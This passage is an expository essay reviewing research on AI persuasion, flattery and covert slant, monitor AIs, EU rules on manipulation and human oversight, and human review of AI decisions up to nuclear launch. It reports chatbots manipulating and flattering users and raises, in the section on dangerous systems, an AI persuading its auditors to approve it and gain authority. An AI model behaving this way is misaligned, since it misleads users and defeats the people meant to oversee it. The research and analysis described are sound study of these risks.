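| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they still did worse than the AI. In the experiments with debaters and ordinary people, none of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI's average. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years.

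The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

An earlier and much larger project had similar results. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Telling a model to give the listener facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

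These results suggest that people are vulnerable because nobody can check 25 factual claims during a nine-minute chat, rather than because the AI finds each person's weak spot. The claims are also often wrong. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. The false claims were probably a by-product of this method rather than the reason it worked, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

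The effects fade. In the 2025 project, between 36% and 42% of the change remained after a month. When the 2026 team followed up with its participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The team could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

The researchers paid all of these people to have a conversation about politics, which few users start by themselves. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,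 whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, which could easily have been chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. When opinion was measured on a finer scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

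The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. When the chatbot did mention it, it did so briefly, and people whose habits gave it more chances to do so were no more persuaded. This group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it.

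This is good evidence that a company could not easily swing an election by slipping arguments into chats about recipes. It is weaker evidence about covert influence in general, because the instructions were deliberately mild and the participants knew they were in a study. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, and for half of them they gave the chatbot hidden instructions to present social media favourably. This moved opinion about half as far as the open conversation on basic income did, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. Hidden slant can therefore work when the person is already discussing the subject, as people asking for advice are.

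### Approval and loneliness

People also want approval, and a chatbot can give them as much as they like. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people discussed a situation from their own lives with an AI model. Some talked to a version instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. This flattery made them less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI.

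Flattery is also hard to notice. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 Americans plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that used several manipulative techniques. Participants followed the chatbot's recommendation 77% of the time when it came with flattery, and marked the flattery as manipulative only 4% of the time. Developers can produce this kind of influence unintentionally, because they train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. OpenAI once withdrew an update to ChatGPT because the updated model endorsed users' harmful or delusional statements.

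Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had an AI model pose as a user of Replika, Character.ai and similar apps, chat for a while and then say goodbye. In one of the tactics they recorded, the app carried on as though the user had not said goodbye. Because the users were simulated, this part of the research is evidence of how the apps behave, but not of how lonely people respond.

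Trials have found mixed effects on loneliness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used a wellbeing app became less lonely over a semester, and faster than students without it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites one study in which a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and another in which texting a human every day helped more. It also cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide, a benefit that anyone considering a ban on such apps would have to weigh.

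*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which participants became less lonely, but also saw less of other people and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The trial had no comparison group without AI, so holidays or the season might explain part of these changes. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) includes such a group. Among 2,895 people willing to give up AI assistants in return for $40 a week, those randomly chosen to do so became less lonely and had more contact with others. This result makes it harder to believe that chatbots in general cure loneliness, though an app built for wellbeing may do more good than a general assistant.

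### Labels and warnings

To protect people, a measure would have to greatly reduce AI's influence and keep doing so over months of use. It would also have to leave people as willing as before to believe true claims, because someone who distrusts everything is safe from manipulation but will also ignore a correct warning about a gas leak.

Labeling a text as AI-made does not protect readers, because it does not make the text less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument for a policy. They told some readers that an AI wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and told the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone who saw one believed the label.

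Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of label on 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. A persuasive chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. At least 98% of people knew they were talking to a machine either way, so almost no one learned anything new from the label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their opinions shifted by only 6.3 points.

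A general warning may protect people nearly as well as seeing a manipulator's instructions to the model, which few manipulators will publish. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave people a short paragraph before the chat, warning that a model can sound confident while being wrong, that someone may have told it to persuade, and that it may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut persuasion by 48%. Telling people which way the model would argue made no further difference.

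This is the best evidence against Zeng's claim as he worded it. A few sentences removed about half of the influence and cost almost nothing. If a warning halved the 13-point effect in the contest with the debaters, AI would be roughly as persuasive as a professional canvasser. Societies have long lived with canvassers, but a canvasser can't talk to millions of people at once, as AI can.

Whether the protection lasts is unknown. Orchinik and Rand, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, measured opinions straight after one conversation, and people who see the same warning every day may stop reading it. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's trust in generative AI as a whole, which is encouraging, but they did not test whether the warning made people worse at accepting accurate arguments. Most of the claims that persuasive models make are accurate, so a warning that halves the models'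 effect could easily make people discount good evidence as well as bad.

### Training people, and setting one AI to watch another

Teaching people to recognise manipulation should protect them for longer than a warning would. In the AI Watchdog experiment, some participants had a lesson on five manipulative techniques before they started. They followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations about 60% of the time, compared with 72% for people who had no help. Each group had only 30 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

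Such lessons have a better record against ordinary misinformation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which training made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. Warnings have not yet been shown to do this. But most of the evidence on training concerns fixed material such as posts and headlines, whereas a chatbot can change its approach when an argument fails. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a set of studies in which lessons on emotional manipulation helped people to spot it, but helped them decide what was true only when they also had a reminder to think about accuracy.

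The AI Watchdog experiment mainly tested a second AI that monitors the first. When the second AI detected a manipulative technique, a cartoon dog beside the conversation barked and the user saw a short question encouraging them to think again. This reduced how often people followed slanted recommendations from 72% to 54%. Half of the people without help chose an expensive, poorly rated hotel that the chatbot favoured, compared with 13% of those with the dog. Making people type an answer before they could continue seemed to weaken the benefit, perhaps because it annoyed them. Oddly, people with the dog resisted the slanted advice more often but were no better at marking manipulative messages.

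Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a much larger effect. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about savings into risky decisions. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without protection, but only 3.3 points (78% less) when alerts named and explained each manipulative tactic.

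The alerts drew on notes that the chatbot had to write before each reply, naming the tactic it would use. A real-life monitor would have only the conversation. Smith and colleagues also tried a model that used the conversation alone. It agreed with human judges little more often than chance, and the two judges agreed with each other only moderately. The AI Watchdog monitor did better, matching the researchers' script about 80% of the time, but it only had to detect five techniques that they had planted. Nobody has a nearly perfect detector, so the 78% indicates what one might achieve rather than what current monitors can do.

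A monitor is also an AI that influences people. Its false alarms can turn them away from good advice, and a dishonest company could use it to discredit rivals. Anyone who accepts Zeng's premise that people cannot trust AI needs some reason to trust the monitor more than the system it checks. Independent ownership would help. So would a much narrower task, because auditors can test a program that only flags flattery more thoroughly than one that talks about everything.

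### Developers' limits and the European ban

Developers can also restrict what their models will do. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories, but was far less effective when instructed to use only accurate information. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Later conversations that corrected the false beliefs could undo the damage. Requiring accuracy favours the truth, which a general warning may not do, but it would not stop a model from misleading people with carefully selected facts.

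Protecting people from AI persuasion also depends on the developer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that several companies now mention manipulation in the documents they publish with new models, though mentioning it does not by itself limit it. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The most persuasive were the Claude models from Anthropic, a company that puts unusual emphasis on safety, so caring about safety does not seem to stop a developer from producing a very persuasive model.

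Manipulators can also avoid the large companies. The 2025 project took a small model that anyone can download and added a program that picked the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies. This raised the shift it produced from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. In other cases the company may be responsible for the slant. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. They suggest that independent auditors regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers, since covert persuasion has to appear there.

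Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the law closest to Zeng's concern. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits AI systems that distort behaviour by exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. In both cases the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company can break these rules unintentionally, because it is enough for the system to have this effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

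Article 5 covers much less than Zeng's phrase "human weaknesses". Fatigue, prejudice and overconfidence are not among the listed vulnerabilities, and loneliness would count only if a court regarded it as a specific social situation. The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban further. A companion app that drove a depressed teenager towards self-harm would be a strong case for prosecution. The covert chatbot in the basic income experiment hid its purpose, but a one-point shift in support for a policy would be hard to call significant harm. A model that persuades by giving many facts, most of them true, might not count as manipulative.

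Researchers also cannot test the ban in a randomized experiment, as they can test a warning, because they cannot exempt randomly chosen Europeans from it. The ban probably deters companies with European customers and money to lose. It would have little effect on a foreign intelligence service, and none on an AI that was pursuing goals its developer did not know about. The Act also exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, which include some of the areas where manipulation could do the most damage.

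### From opinions to dangerous systems

These experiments all fall far short of showing that AI could cause human extinction through persuasion. They concern housing policy, hotel bookings and gifts of less than a pound. Participants lost nothing by changing their minds, and most of the effect had gone within a year. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. That is remarkable, but supporting a policy in a survey is a much smaller step than helping to release a virus.

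A political campaign has to shift many people's views slightly, whereas an AI that needed access to a dangerous laboratory might have to change only one person's mind, but by a lot. Suppose that 100 people could each grant that access alone, and that each independently had a 1% chance, *q*, of giving in. The chance that at least one would give in would be 63%, the same as for a yearly risk of 1% over a century. If every request instead needed the agreement of two people, the chance for each pair would be *q*², or 0.01%, and the chance that any of 100 separate pairs would give in would be about 1%. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured *q* for laboratory managers or military officers, who have training, colleagues and a lot to lose. But the calculation shows why the average effect on volunteers is a poor guide to the danger, and why requiring two people to agree could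 reduce the risk more than a warning that halves *q*.

Some findings that are reassuring about elections are much less so when an official asks an AI for advice on a decision. Persuasion fades within months, but a false belief that lasts ten minutes can be enough for the official to give an order, and correcting it after the order has gone out is too late. The covert chatbot in the American experiment failed largely because its subject rarely came up. An official who asks for advice brings up the subject every time, and the side experiment on social media suggests that a hidden slant can work under those conditions.

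Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that an AI with the wrong goals could try to persuade the people who audit it. If it succeeded, they might approve a dangerous system and give it more authority, while humans still appeared to be in control. The two-person rule has a similar weakness, because it depends on the two people judging independently. If both rely on the same AI for information, an argument that convinces one will probably convince the other. At least one of them would need a source of information that the AI does not control, and enough time to use it, since much of AI's advantage over the debaters came from speed.

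## When a person must approve the machine's decision

The most common form of final control requires a person to approve an AI's decision before it takes effect, or allows a person to overrule it. A bank might let software assess loan applications but require an employee to approve every refusal, hoping to catch the software's mistakes. This can fail even if the AI is not manipulating anyone, because reviewers miss some errors and make new ones by overturning correct decisions.

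### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who do this must be able to:

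- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

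For most high-risk systems, Article 14 requires only that a person be able to step in, not that they approve each decision. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But European or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, where a false match may do the most harm.

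The Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias. It requires developers to enable awareness of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). That is a weaker duty than reducing it, since a tired employee can know about the bias and still click "approve". Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

Article 14 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the rules applied. The delay would be more useful if those standards made companies test whether their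 reviewers catch errors.

### Why reviewers miss errors

A nurse may overlook a patient's decline because the monitor gave no alarm, or give the wrong dose because the software recommended it. Both are examples of automation bias. Accurate systems can make it worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because someone who has checked hundreds of correct answers has learned that checking is usually a waste of time.

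Telling people to be more suspicious would not solve the problem, because they can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A good reviewer has to know which machine outputs to reject. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The opposite happened in 2003, when errors by the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

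Judging a machine's decision takes skill, and people lose skills they do not use. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research on doctors who used AI during endoscopy, which examines the inside of the body with a camera. Repeatedly deferring to the AI could make the doctors worse at diagnosis without it. Loss of skill also threatens final human control. A hospital has the formal right to switch off its diagnostic software, but it will hesitate to do so if none of its doctors can manage without the software.

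Reviewers may also have too much to do. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, said that people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Someone who must review 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, with no breaks. AI tends to increase the load, because it produces recommendations faster than people can check them. When AI also allows a smaller staff to do the same work, each decision gets less human attention. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American army corps, using an AI system called Maven, identified targets about as well as a unit of more than 2,000 had done during the invasion of Iraq.

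### When people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI each did a task alone and how well they did it together. In nearly all of them, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

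People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If only accuracy mattered, it would on average have been better to use the stronger of the two alone.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. One group of researchers tested both situations with the same design. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people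 who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine.

AI has improved greatly since 2023 and now outperforms people at many more tasks. At those tasks, a human reviewer is likely to lower average accuracy, which weakens the case for giving a human the last word on everything. But higher average accuracy may not justify letting the machine decide alone, as some people propose, because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. A person's veto may be most valuable against a mistake too rare to affect the average.

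Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference to the results. This weakens the case that such tools will make oversight effective, though Article 14 relies partly on them to help people interpret a system's output.

### How often people follow wrong answers

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries saw pictures of aircraft for up to ten seconds and had to decide whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The people who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the strongest. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge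 of AI makes people overconfident about it. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. On the easier pictures, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the AI had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Members of the public responded almost the same way in both cases.

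Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, which at West Point includes training in AI, may explain the difference, though they could not prove it. Another likely reason is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft, so they had a better basis for rejecting the machine's answers. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing.

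In the aircraft experiments, everyone had to give an answer before seeing the advice. Shaw and Nave instead let people consult a chatbot before answering. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others.

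In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

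The 80% figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of by themselves, so many participants would have made the same mistake without it. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure because it compares people who had the chatbot with people who did not. The drop is still large, given that nobody had to use the chatbot or accept its answers.

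Shaw and Nave also tested the effects of time pressure and of giving people a reason to be careful. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Among people who used the chatbot regularly, accuracy on the puzzles it got wrong fell from 20% to 12%. In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for everyone else, but still accepted more than half.

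Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting a machine. *Bias in the loop* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort, as did people who liked AI. Approving a suggestion is usually quicker than correcting it, so many review systems have this problem.

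Professionals might take more care than these participants, none of whom could lose a job or harm a patient by approving a wrong answer. But professionals also review far more cases, and errors are much rarer in their work than in these experiments.

### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. The table compares two reviewers, using made-up figures for their abilities.

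| | Weak reviewer | Strong reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the machine's errors caught | 30% | 90% |
| Share of correct decisions wrongly overturned | 3% | 0.1% |
| Machine errors that remain | 140 | 20 |
| New errors | 294 | about 10 |
| Final error rate | 4.3% | 0.3% |

The weak reviewer corrects 60 of the machine's 200 errors but wrongly overturns 294 of its 9,800 correct decisions, so the error rate more than doubles. The reviewer overturns only 3% of the correct decisions, but the machine is right so often that this adds more errors than the 140 the reviewer misses.

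To put this as a formula, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The final error rate is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer catches more errors than they add. This requires *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If the machine gets 2% of decisions wrong and the reviewer catches 30% of those errors, review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than about 0.6% of the correct decisions.

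Reducing errors through human review becomes harder as the machine improves. Once the machine's error rate falls below about 0.11%, even the strong reviewer adds more errors than they remove. The reviewer would probably also get worse, because they would see an error only about once in 900 cases and have little reason to stay alert.

### Why a costly veto may be worth keeping

Some errors matter much more than others. Suppose that software makes a million decisions at a chemical plant. An ordinary mistake wastes £100 of product, but one of the decisions would cause an explosion. The weak reviewer would add about 23,400 ordinary mistakes, costing £2.34 million, but would have a 30% chance of preventing the explosion. Using the reviewer is worthwhile if the explosion would cost more than £7.8 million. An explosion that killed several people could easily cost more than that.

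Nearly all of this cost comes from reviewing harmless decisions. If engineers could identify the roughly one in a thousand decisions that might cause an explosion, the reviewer could check only those. Added mistakes would fall to about 23, and the veto would be worth having if the explosion cost more than £7,800. The reviewer would also have a thousand times as long for each decision, so would probably do better than the weak reviewer in the table.

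Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) propose a different way to divide the work, based on an online fact-checking experiment. They found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and to send people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. This is a good way to reduce mistakes overall but would be a bad way to prevent a disaster, because if the AI were confidently wrong about the dangerous valve, nobody would check its decision. A person should review that decision however confident the AI is.

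A veto prevents disasters only if refusing is safe. Refusing to open a valve usually is, but refusing an emergency shutdown could cause an explosion, and a reviewer who overturns 3% of correct decisions might refuse three necessary shutdowns in every hundred. Article 14 is meant to address this by requiring that a system halt in a safe state, but an aircraft cannot halt in flight. The case for a veto is strongest when the action is irreversible and waiting does little harm, which is one reason people want a human to approve any nuclear launch.

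The reviewer must also have a real chance of noticing the catastrophic error. If no human would recognise the error, the veto adds ordinary mistakes without preventing the catastrophe.

### Review as an excuse

Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use an unreliable program can reassure the public that an official will make the final decision. If the program then harms someone, the agency and the company that sold the program can blame the official.

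Suppose a welfare office has software that wrongly accuses 20% of the honest claimants it checks. Most people would consider this unacceptable. The office might answer that a caseworker reviews every accusation, but if the caseworker catches 30% of the false ones, the office still wrongly accuses 14% of these claimants. If the public accepted the program only because the office promised this review, the promise left the wrongly accused claimants worse off.

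Green's argument about whether to adopt such a system is convincing, but it does not follow that an office already using one should dismiss its caseworkers. Without them, the share of people wrongly accused would rise from 14% to 20%, and claimants would have nobody to plead with. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, by showing that it is appropriate for the decision and providing evidence that the proposed form of review works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm's use. Article 14 falls short of this, because a system could comply without anyone measuring how many errors the reviewers catch.

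### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to reach a different conclusion from the machine. If cases arrive faster than people can examine them, the organisation should hire more reviewers, slow the machine down or have people review only the most dangerous cases. If it cuts the time for each case instead, it will appear to control every decision, but the 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's experiment suggests that the reviews would be poor.

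Reviewers also need information that does not come from the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI systems did better than either alone because people and AI made different mistakes. A doctor who reads only the AI's summary of a patient will tend to repeat its mistakes, but one who examines the patient may notice something it missed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites research in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently by making good use of information it did not have. Other judges did worse than the algorithm, so extra information helps only people who know how to use it. Reviewers should also record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as the cadets did.

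Reviewers need more than a "reject" button to have the authority to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may override the system and that doing so does not harm their careers. A manager who ranks caseworkers by the number of files they close punishes those who stop to question one. Officials also have less to explain when they approve a machine's mistake than when they wrongly overrule it, because they can say they followed the recommendation. Unless the organisation corrects that imbalance, its reviewers will learn to approve. Refusing should also take no more clicks or paperwork than approving.

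Finally, reviewers need practice at refusing, and they get little of it when the machine is rarely wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training them on cases where the answer is known to be wrong. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real luggage, then tell the screener whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many threats they catch. An organisation could test its AI reviewers in the same way and also measure how often they reject correct decisions. It needs both numbers to work out whether review reduces errors. Doing some cases entirely without the AI would help reviewers keep their skills. But planted errors can only imitate mistakes that somebody has already thought of, so a reviewer who catches 90% of them may catch far fewer of the unfamiliar ones.

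## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty at the command centre for Oko, a network of early-warning satellites. Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov's orders were to pass such a warning up the chain of command, to leaders who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told his superiors that the alarm was false and waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

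### What the false alarm proves

Petrov doubted the satellite warning because of what he knew from other sources. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, so an attack with five made little sense. He was an engineer and knew that Oko was new and might be faulty. Ground radar showed nothing, although missiles so early in their flight would still have been below its horizon. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

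The episode shows that a person can use knowledge the machine lacks to catch an error its designers did not foresee, but not that people usually will. Petrov thought that a colleague with purely military training might have passed the warning on. He may not have prevented a war, since his superiors might also have rejected the warning. A simple program might have done as well as he did if someone had thought to make it treat warnings of small attacks as doubtful unless radar confirmed them.

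In January 1995, Russian operators passed on a false alarm. Scientists had launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and it looked like a missile on radar. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and Russia's nuclear forces spent about eight minutes on high alert before standing down. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar crew had not received the notice.

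### How often an alarm is real

Suppose that false alarms come on one day in 10,000, that real attacks come on one day in a million, and that the warning system never misses an attack. In a million days there would be about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm would be real about 1% of the time. If *a* is the chance of a real attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

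*a* / (*a* + *f*)

These rates are invented, but they show why nobody should connect the alarm directly to the missiles. If false alarms occurred on one day in 10,000, there would be one about every 27 years, and with a direct connection each would start a nuclear war. RAND's team expected such a war to leave survivors, but it could still kill billions of people.

A second source of evidence changes the odds a great deal. Suppose a separate radar network is right 99% of the time. If it also reports missiles, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1% to about 50%, and if it reports nothing, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. The radar would help much less if the same AI program interpreted both signals, because one flaw could corrupt both interpretations.

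AI could also make warnings more reliable, which is a good reason to use it in early-warning systems. But even if better software reduced false alarms to one day in 100,000, only about 9% of alarms would be real.

The result also depends on how likely an attack is that day. If a severe crisis raised the chance of attack to one in 1,000 and the false alarm rate stayed the same, an alarm would be real about 91% of the time. Tensions were high in September 1983 because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, so 1% may have been too low an estimate of the chance that Petrov's alarm was real. Nobody can measure the true figure, since no nuclear power has attacked another with nuclear weapons.

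### Between the sensor and the launch order

Before a leader can order a launch, staff have to interpret the sensor data, judge what the enemy intends, draw up possible responses and brief the leader. Someone then has to transmit the order. AI could do part of every stage, for example by merging satellite and radar signals into one estimate of how likely an attack is, summarising intelligence about the enemy, or writing the list of options. Armed forces have been exploring such uses for years. The US Department of Defense was testing five language models for military planning in July 2023, according to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

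A government could use AI at all of these stages and still say truthfully that a human decides. But in a case like Petrov's, the officer's screen might read "attack confirmed, 97% confidence". That single figure would hide the small number of missiles, the untried satellites and the lack of radar confirmation. The president would then receive three options, all forms of retaliation, and have eight minutes to choose. The president would formally have final control, but almost anyone in that position would launch.

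Rivera and colleagues warn that if officials came to rely on the AI's advice, it could in effect make the decisions. Automation bias is one way they could come to rely on it. Kahn and colleagues point out that senior commanders' decisions about military AI can also cause harm, whatever the biases of the people who operate it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several teams have tried to find out what language models would recommend in a crisis by having them play national leaders. Rivera and colleagues ran early games with five models from 2023. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. They ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios.

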